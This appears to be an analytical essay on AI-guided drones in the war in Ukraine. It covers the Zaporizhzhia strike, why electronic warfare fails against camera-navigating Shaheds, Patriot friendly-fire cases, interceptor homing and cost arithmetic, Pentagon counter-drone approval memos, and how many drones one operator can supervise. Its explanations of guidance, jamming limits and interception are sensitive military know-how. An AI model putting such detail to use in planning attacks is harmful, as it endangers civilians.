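On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank. Before it could do so, the drone failed to get round a building beside the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

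Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and a forensic team examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what they reported:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin computers.
- The data on the fatal drone's computer was not encrypted. It included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

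The target code matters most, because everything else on the list is consistent with a drone that only flies to a stored location. It is also the hardest item for outsiders to check. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the reporters relied on Ukrainian officials for what the code contained. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone.

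Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions could fit the same facts, since people had chosen the station and the class of object, and the software only had to find an object of that class when the drone arrived.

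Beskrestnov said the day after the strike that Russia was using AI on ordinary Molniyas along the whole front. He said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month. Most Molniyas have a pilot, so this figure shows only how far the software could spread.

### Kyiv's two electronic-warfare domes

In the same interview, Beskrestnov said fully automated Shaheds were "only a matter of time". In 2025, Tom's Hardware had already reported a Ukrainian officer's claim that one variant, the MS001, identified targets on its own.

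By December Beskrestnov was describing such drones as a present danger. On 2 December 2026 Russian drones attacked Kyiv throughout the day. Around 4 p.m. one struck near the National Opera, and the attack damaged the German embassy. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports at least 9 dead and 49 injured across the capital.

That day Beskrestnov explained that two electronic-warfare "domes" protect the city. One stops Shaheds from using GPS, and the other cuts the radio links of Shaheds that a person is steering. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia has put cameras and mesh radios on long-range drones. In a mesh, each drone passes on the others' signals, so a distant pilot can see the city and aim. A drone that navigates with its own camera and computer needs neither GPS nor a radio link, so neither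 dome stops it. In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026), Beskrestnov says electronic warfare cannot redirect these drones either. Ukraine has to shoot them down, and all the missiles that work are imported.

Beskrestnov's statement that the drones were now hitting Kyiv "practically 'at random'" is puzzling, because a drone with working image matching can determine its position and should hit its assigned target. Perhaps the drones rely partly on satellites, lose their position under the first dome and fall back on cruder software. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a summary of a Financial Times report, gives Beskrestnov's description of two such programs. The standard one searches for a target until the drone runs out of fuel, and the other makes the drone strike anywhere. Only the first involves target selection,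 since a lost drone needs no AI to dive on whatever is beneath it.

Others think the hits in the centre were deliberate. Skuratov also cites Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who thinks they reflect a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. Until early September, Russia had rarely attacked the government and diplomatic quarter by day, for fear of killing foreign diplomats. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelenskyy's office, accused Russia of openly targeting the missions of partner countries. One of Zelenskyy's advisers instead attributes the strikes on Kyiv to nearly random machine guidance, though each could be right about different drones.

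Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a further theory from the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate its AI guidance. A simpler possible explanation for the daylight timing is that ordinary cameras work poorly in the dark. The Molfar and AIN investigation does not settle the matter, because it came out before the strikes and shows only which guidance systems Russia had available, not which of them reached the opera house.

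### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar and Matt Mande published in July 2026, first states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But it later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The two statements are mostly compatible if they apply different standards. By end-to-end autonomy, Bondar and Mande mean a drone that receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon concerns only selecting and engaging targets. A V2U flying a route that somebody planned could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition without having end-to-end autonomy. However, the paper never draws this distinction, and it calls the V2U "fully autonomous"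 in the same passage that denies anyone has achieved end-to-end autonomy. Bondar's longer study says more cautiously that Russia has "likely" fielded such a system.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some V2Us and Molniyas fly without an operator | No modem or antenna in the wreckage, no transmissions | Documented |
| They navigate by stored images | Terrain images on recovered computers | Documented |
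| Their software recognises classes of object | YOLOv5 on the V2U, target code on a Molniya | Documented, by Ukrainian examiners only |
| A drone chose its own target in combat | Target code and no radio link | Inferred, with good reason |
| Gerans over Kyiv chose their own targets | Beskrestnov's account and the pattern of hits | Asserted |

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the drones' autonomy. Russian manufacturers advertise it, and Ukrainian officials want missiles and tighter sanctions. The maker of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would suggest advanced automatic guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

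### Responsibility when nobody was watching

People still make decisions in a strike without an operator. Whoever planned the Zaporizhzhia attack chose the station and loaded a program that treats propane tanks as targets. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed these trials at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at military recruitment centres. The drone's own contribution to the three deaths seems to have been a steering error, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates can also hit a wall.

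Responsibility for the V2U attack of May 2025 is harder to attribute if no pilot intervened, because then nobody chose those particular vehicles or people. Investigators could still hold the commander responsible for releasing the drones over that area with that target list, much as they would someone who laid mines there. To show recklessness, they would want the drones' confidence threshold and their error rate in testing. The record of the threshold is usually destroyed when a drone explodes, and the Russian unit keeps the test results.

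Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even an error rate of 25 per cent would not deter an attacker, who can make up for it by sending more drones. If Russia sends three drones to the same area at that error rate, the chance that at least one picks the correct target is over 98 per cent. But out of 60 drones, about 15 would attack the wrong target, which over a city often means people or homes. Kramer reports that some experts argue instead that weapons able to see before they strike are safer than shells and bombs that cannot. Whether they are safer depends on what the programmers told them to look for. Nobody has a separate count of civilians killed by self-targeting drones. The United Nations figure that Skuratov cites, 372 civilians killed in October 2026 in territory Kyiv controls, covers every kind of weapon.

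### What a tool-only rule would have to forbid

A hardware ban would not work. Nvidia's Jetson Orin module costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers stock it widely. The Insider reports that the Orin in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile left the factory in March 2025, after broad export restrictions had taken effect. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the module in several types of weapon. A ban on image matching would also cover the Tomahawk, and no state that owns the missile is likely to accept that.

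The remaining issue is the software's choice among objects that no person has picked out. A rule that only requires a person to select "a specific group of targets", in the Pentagon's phrase, could permit the Zaporizhzhia drone, since the propane tanks at one named station are arguably such a group. A useful rule would therefore also have to limit where the drone may search and for how long. A search radius of 100 m covers about 0.03 km². A radius of 5 km covers 79 km², 2,500 times as much, and may contain thousands of objects the planner has never seen. Aguirre's looser definition would probably exclude the Zaporizhzhia drone and the later V2Us, since nobody can call them back.

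Such a rule would barely limit an army's attacks on fixed targets, because image matching can guide a drone to a power station through both domes. It would matter more for moving targets far behind the front. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out that hitting them with a person in control requires a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, and self-targeting drones need neither. These drones also don't need pilots, whom both armies hunt. Ukraine has the same incentives. Despite the ban on fully autonomous operation, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza.

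Verification would be even harder. Suppose a drone hits a propane tank. Its planner may have given the software the tank's coordinates, a photograph of that particular tank, or only the general class of target. From the ground, the flight and the explosion look the same in all three cases. Radio silence suggests that no pilot was steering, but it does not reveal whether the target was stored in advance or found by the software. To determine that, the defender needs the drone's memory, which so far has meant recovering a computer that survived the strike and that the Russians had not encrypted.

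## Interceptor drones and automated air defence

Electronic warfare does little against a drone that navigates with its own camera, so the defender has to physically intercept it. Navies and armies have let computers handle much of air defence for over forty years, and governments have rarely objected.

### Phalanx, Patriot and the shootdowns of 2003

The US Navy began fitting the Phalanx gun to its ships in 1980. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute but is effective only within about 1.5 km, which an anti-ship missile flying at 300 m/s covers in five seconds. In automatic mode, the computer tracks the gun's own shells and corrects the aim. The sailor at the console can stop the gun, but five seconds is barely enough to understand what it is firing at, so the more important human decision is the crew's earlier one to switch on automatic mode.

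Automatic fire can hit friendly forces in a crowded area. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to divert an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles at much longer range. An operator approves each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

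During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

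A person approved the shot at the Tornado. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. It blamed several things together:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
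- The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed without warning its crew.

The F/A-18 case came closer to a machine firing by itself. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied in case the threat was real. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more operator involvement. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million could produce two shootdowns.

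Keeping a person in the loop did not save the Tornado, because the person had no better information than the machine and little time to question it. People can also do worse than the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was diving at them.

### How an interceptor drone finds and hits its target

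Interceptor drones are built to destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine's Sting, made by the volunteer group Wild Hornets, is a bullet-shaped quadcopter that flies at over 300 km/h and carries a small explosive charge. Merops, an American system developed by a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, uses a small winged drone. Poland and Romania began fielding it in late 2025, after Russian drones entered their airspace.

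An interceptor's camera covers too little of the sky to find targets unaided, so radar has to locate them first. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a network of airborne and ground radars, other sensors and software that directs fighters and interceptors to their targets. Crews see the results on a tablet. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press report, follows a machine-gun unit in Kyiv whose commander watches red markers cross the circle of airspace the unit must protect.

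An interceptor crew launches towards the marker. The pilot flies by video until the target appears, usually as a warm spot in a thermal camera, and then either rams it by hand or locks on and lets software steer. Merops can also finish the interception with its own sensors if jamming cuts the link. The handover resembles terminal guidance on an attack drone, but a flying target moves too fast for the interceptor simply to point at it. Homing software commonly uses a rule called proportional navigation:

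a = N × V_c × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration the software commands, V_c is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target is changing, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the interceptor will hit the target, so the software keeps turning the interceptor until ω is zero.

Fast targets are harder to intercept partly because, in this equation, the required acceleration rises with closing speed. If the direction to the target turns at two degrees a second and N is 4, the interceptor has to pull about 1.4 g at a closing speed of 100 m/s and about 4 g at 278 m/s. A light quadcopter may not manage 4 g.

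### The cost of a kill

The expected ammunition cost per kill is the price of one shot divided by its chance of success. A Sting costs roughly $2,500, so if one in three hits, a kill costs about $7,500. A Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, or $45,000 per kill at the same hit rate. Patriot's newest missile costs around $4 million, and crews often fire two at a target. For the price of those two missiles, Ukraine could buy about 3,200 Stings.

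Estimates of what a propeller-driven Shahed costs Russia centre on about $35,000. Ukraine spends less on Stings than Russia spends on the drone if more than about 7 per cent of the Stings hit. For Merops, the break-even rate is about 43 per cent. These sums leave out the cost of radars and crews. They also leave out the value of whatever the Shahed would have destroyed, which could justify using a much more expensive interceptor. But Ukraine has too few expensive missiles to use them on thousands of drones a month.

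Cheap interceptors worked well against propeller drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March 2026, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May. In December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 per cent, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

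### Five seconds, and then fewer than two

If a pilot first sees a target 500 m away and the distance closes at 100 m/s, the pilot has five seconds. In general, the time is t = R / V_c, where R is the distance at first sight and V_c is the closing speed, which depends heavily on the direction of approach.

A propeller Shahed cruises at about 185 km/h. An interceptor approaching from behind at 300 km/h closes at only 115 km/h, or 32 m/s, so from 500 m away the pilot has almost 16 seconds to aim and can try again after a miss. This slow approach is much of the reason human pilots do well against propeller drones.

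Jet-powered drones can be too fast for interceptors to catch from behind. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, according to ABC News. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) puts the jets at around 400 km/h, while *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine is building simulators for jet drones it expects to reach 900 km/h. Interceptors that are too slow to chase a drone have to meet it from the front, so the two approach each other at their combined speed.

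The table assumes an interceptor that can turn at 3 g, a pilot who needs one second to recognise the target and react, and software that needs a tenth of a second. The last two columns give the largest sideways error that the pilot and the software could each still correct, calculated as ½a(t − delay)².

| Encounter | Closing speed | Time from 500 m | Pilot can correct | Software can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
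| Reference case | 100 m/s | 5.0 s | 240 m | 360 m |
| 400 km/h jet, 350 km/h interceptor, head-on | 208 m/s | 2.4 s | 29 m | 79 m |
| 600 km/h jet, 400 km/h interceptor, head-on | 278 m/s | 1.8 s | 10 m | 43 m |
| 900 km/h jet, 400 km/h interceptor, head-on | 361 m/s | 1.4 s | 2 m | 25 m |

In the reference case, the software performs better than a pilot, but a pilot is adequate. Against a 900 km/h drone, the pilot must already be on a collision course when the target comes into view. Radar is unlikely to locate a fast drone precisely enough for that, so automatic homing is almost required. Faster interceptors could again chase the drone from behind, but Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that eight Ukrainian makers had declared their interceptors ready the previous winter and that the interceptors proved unready in combat.

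Gun crews have lost even more time. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Jet drones are only two to three times as fast as propeller drones, so height probably accounts for the rest of this tenfold drop. If a heavy machine gun reaches 2 km, a propeller drone that passes directly overhead at a height of 1 km stays within reach for about 3.5 km, or 67 seconds. A jet flying overhead at 600 km/h and a height of 1.9 km stays within reach for 1.2 km, or about 7 seconds.

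A person can still choose the target. A radar that detects drones 30 km away gives nearly ten minutes' warning of a propeller-driven Shahed and three minutes' warning of a jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h. In that time, someone can confirm that the target is hostile, approve the interception and leave the last two seconds to software. Under the Pentagon's definition, the interceptor would still be a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose its target. Human approval becomes the bottleneck when dozens of targets appear at once, or when a low-flying drone stays below the radar's horizon until it is close.

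### Does each side's autonomy drive the other's?

Some people expect a ratchet in which autonomous attackers force the defender to automate, the automated defence succeeds, the attacker responds with larger and faster attacks, and neither side can safely reduce its automation. If this is right, a tool-only limit would become harder to maintain with every round. The air war over Ukraine in 2026 is probably the best test so far, and it supports some parts of the claim much better than others.

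There is good evidence that successful defence prompts a stronger attack. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi describe interceptors gaining the upper hand in the spring, after which Russian launches noticeably declined. Russia then launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. By late November, jets made up almost 60 per cent of the long-range drones it launched, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). But Russia already had jet drones before that spring. A photograph from Ukrainian military intelligence, published with Mukhina's *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (2026), shows a jet-powered Geran-3 from September 2025. Interceptors probably explain why Russia built so many more.

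Ukraine's defences then improved, and Russia increased its launches again. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of the 2,730 jets launched in September (Fenbert). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted 2,688 jets intercepted in October (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third got through that month. Together, the two October figures imply roughly 4,000 launches. In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jets.

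| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per month | Share stopped | Jets getting through per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,000 | about 67% | about 1,340 |
| Late November, at that week's pace | about 4,800 | 77% | about 1,090 |

The September row is uncertain. The ministry later counted 1,935 jets intercepted that month, which would be 71 per cent of 2,730 and leave only about 800 getting through. Zelenskyy spoke before the month was over, and its last days went unusually well. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported that a record 84 per cent were stopped. Although Ukraine's gunners and pilots had improved greatly, the number getting through by late November had either fallen by only about a tenth or risen by more than a third, depending on which September count is right.

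Neither side has shown signs of stopping. According to Zelenskyy, captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukrainian manufacturers are building their own jet engines and training AI to help guide interceptors.

The first step of the ratchet claim is its weakest. Speed and numbers put pressure on Ukraine's defenders, and a remotely piloted jet at 600 km/h is just as hard to hit as an autonomous one. The attackers' autonomy matters mainly because it makes jamming useless, which leaves more drones to shoot down. Ukraine's recent improvement also owes much to piloted aircraft. Drapatyi said F-16s account for 40 per cent of the jet drones brought down. A ground robot, gun turrets and, according to Kryzhanivska, a Ukrainian laser called Blysk have also shot down jet drones.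 Fully autonomous interceptors have played no clear part in the improvement.

The F-16s may not be able to sustain this rate. Forty per cent of 871 is about 350 drones a week, or 18,000 a year. If each took one air-to-air missile, Ukraine would need several times the recent American output of the two main types that F-16s carry. Pilots can use guns and cheaper guided rockets for some kills, but Drapatyi said missile supply was already a problem. Fast interceptors are the obvious replacement, but they are scarce. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026), Ukraine was testing five kinds in early October and expected to have about 400 of one model by the end of the month. At October's rate of attack, 400 interceptors would last three days, even if every one hit. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and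 training pilots to fly them could take six months.

Ukraine's shortage of trained pilots is likely to drive automation more than any Russian advance in AI will. If a novice can launch an interceptor at a radar marker and let software guide it to the target, Ukraine can field thousands of them without first training as many skilled pilots.

### Why shooting at machines meets fewer objections

The main moral and legal objections to autonomous weapons concern their use against people. Critics say a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise surrender, cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and should not decide that a human being will die. An attack drone has nobody aboard, and once it is heading for a city there is little doubt about its purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous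 weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons it proposed restrictions, such as limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would include an incoming Shahed.

Holding fire also has different consequences in defence than in attack. Civilians in a town are usually safer if an attack drone holds fire when its target identification is uncertain, but if an interceptor holds fire, the Shahed it was meant to stop can go on to hit an apartment block. The Pentagon's policy reflects this difference by exempting some supervised defensive systems from senior review.

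The remaining objections are about mistakes and debris. American state and local officers who train to counter drones learn to identify whether a drone is authorised or hostile, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Over Ukraine, misidentifying an aircraft could kill a friendly pilot. F-16s hunt jet drones in the same sky as the interceptors, and to a thermal camera F-16s and jet drones both look like small, fast objects with hot exhausts. If Ukraine lets interceptors select their own targets, it will face the same problem as the Patriot crews of 2003, with far more launches and much cheaper sensors. Restricting automatic mode to areas that friendly aircraft avoid would reduce the danger but leave gaps between the two kinds of defence.

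A ban that exempts defence would also be easy to get round, because the same equipment can be used to attack. The Skynode S computer can guide an interceptor into a Shahed or an FPV drone into a truck. Developers would have to retrain the recognition software on ground targets and fit a suitable warhead. Telling a truck from its surroundings is harder than finding a warm spot in an empty sky, and telling a military truck from a civilian one is harder still. An army that cared little about telling military trucks from civilian ones could convert its interceptors quickly. Russia has already turned older air-defence weapons on ground targets, firing S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at Ukrainian cities.

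### The Pentagon's 2026 counter-drone memos

American policy has been moving towards faster approval of defensive systems. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that replaced about ten older memos, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that commanders of bases in the United States no longer have to wait for a drone to cross the fence line before engaging it, and that they can treat unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat.

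A memo dated 28 September 2026, released on 2 October, dealt with how quickly those commanders get their equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that reviewers must now treat delay itself as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives the detailed terms:

- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.
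- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- A new department-wide process should cut the time to authorise tested systems from months to days or weeks.
- Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when tests show low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who denies a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
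- If officials have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons, so it does not take a person out of any firing decision. It does make refusing more trouble than approving for the official responsible. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials are to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. That adviser works for the body whose job is to get the systems into service.

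Five federal departments agreed in November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment, according to *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026). The process could catch some problems that a hurried military review misses. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already warned in a June letter to Hegseth that shortening the testing of autonomous weapons in general could endanger American troops and allies.

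The most important words for autonomy in the October memo are probably "material change". A software update can turn an interceptor that pursues a target its pilot chose into one that finds its own targets, without altering the airframe, warhead or radio. If reviewers treat that update as routine maintenance, the earlier safety review will still apply.

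## Drone swarms and how many machines one person can control

Ukraine is short of people to fly its attack drones as well as its interceptors. A single FPV strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide whether to attack. At that rate, flying a hundred drones at once would need 300 to 600 people. Terminal guidance makes the pilot's job easier but does not remove it. To save more labour, one person has to control several drones, which leaves each drone unattended most of the time.

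### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a figure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. Each robot takes up a fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

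fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an operator can leave each drone alone for 50 seconds and then has to spend 10 seconds on it. The operator can attend to five other drones in those 50 seconds, so one person can run six.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (an FPV flown by hand) | Continuous | 1 |
| 50 s | 10 s | 6 |
| 50 s | 5 s | 11 |
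| 290 s | 10 s | 30 |
| 990 s | 10 s | 100 |

Autonomy raises neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without its operator's attention. A robot that can steer around trees needs its operator less often than one that stops at each tree. But autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods but takes its orders in formal logic. Its operator would need so long to write the orders that the gain would disappear. In the last row of the table, the operator gives each drone only 36 seconds of attention an hour.

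The formula assumes that only one drone needs attention at a time. If the six drones in the example each need attention at random for 10 seconds in every 60, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. Someone who switches between drones also has to work out again what each one is doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added both delays to a simulation of several drones, and the number one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, the number fell by 36 per cent. A 67 per cent cut would reduce the six drones to two, and a 36 per cent cut would reduce them to about four.

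The number of drones one person can control also depends on how much that person trusts them. An operator who checks a drone every 20 seconds gets little benefit from its ability to fly unattended for 50 seconds. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can, and reports an experiment in which the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could control.

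*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, reports that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. This is probably because irregular timing sometimes leaves the operator with nothing to do, and extra robots fill those gaps. But the result comes from mathematics and simulation, and it suits robots that can wait, such as survey robots, which lose only a little time in a queue. An attack drone that has to wait may lose its target or run out of battery.

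### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence on large groups of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2017. Its goal, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), was for small infantry units to use large teams of air and ground robots. The last of its six field experiments took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm there.

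The commanders wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. They issued "tactics", such as surveying a building, rather than steering vehicles themselves. A central program called the dispatcher could pick suitable vehicles nearby, which then planned their own routes. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise.

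About 3 per cent of 12,181 workload estimates over twelve shifts were in the overload range. The share rose to 16 per cent during 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the commander sent out 74 real vehicles, many more than once. The commander had rated their stress at the top of a seven-point scale before the shift. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles.

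Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the 103 vehicles they sent out included simulated ones and were never all active at once. Both commanders had helped to build the system. The largest shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of a different task.

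The longest overload, a little over four minutes, came when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The size of the swarm had little to do with it. At another point the position reports were at least half a minute late, and one commander said afterwards, "We were flying blind."

The commander also had a lot of help from people who swapped batteries, acted as safety spotters and ran the dispatcher. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an OFFSET team reports that it needed five kinds of role, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator and a "swarm health engineer".

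For weapons, the biggest limitation is that the robots had almost nothing difficult to recognise, because DARPA marked enemies, civilians and bombs with printed tags similar to QR codes. The team had tried live video in earlier experiments and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was scarce and vehicles often lost contact. One person could send about a hundred robots round a town, but could not have looked at what each one was about to attack.

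Most newer trials with published numbers are smaller or simulated. *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units* (Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues, 2024) describes work in Norway in which up to 40 simulated drones supported mechanised units. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes ten quadcopters that flew over snowy forest and sent video to soldiers.

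Enemy fire would change the size of a swarm without warning. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour. When the swarm grew by eight drones between clips, they did worse than with a steady swarm of the same size, and when it shrank by eight they did better. Changes of two drones barely affected accuracy. After a small decrease, though, the volunteers rated their workload at least as high as with a steady swarm of the same size. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with surprises.

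### Three drones and a crew of three

In most of Russia's mass drone launches, which people often call swarms, each Shahed follows a route that its crew loaded before take-off. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, strategists sometimes call a hundred of these a "rudimentary swarm". A better test of a true swarm is whether another drone takes over the job when the defender shoots one down. In a mass launch, the others carry on as before, and the lost drone's target may survive.

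The best-documented true swarms in combat are small. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets drones coordinate an attack. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that operations typically use three drones and that some units have launched eight. Tests had used up to 25 drones, and the company was preparing one with 100. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a reconnaissance drone maps the route and the bombers set their own order of attack. The company's founder told Mind.ua in *Lords of the Swarm* that people still make the final decision to strike.

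Defense One (2025) reports that the software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. If those three run the usual three drones, there is still one person per drone, although CSIS's count implies at least three people per drone. If they run eight, each person handles nearly three. Both ratios are well below the six drones per person in the fan-out example, and much further below OFFSET's hundred.

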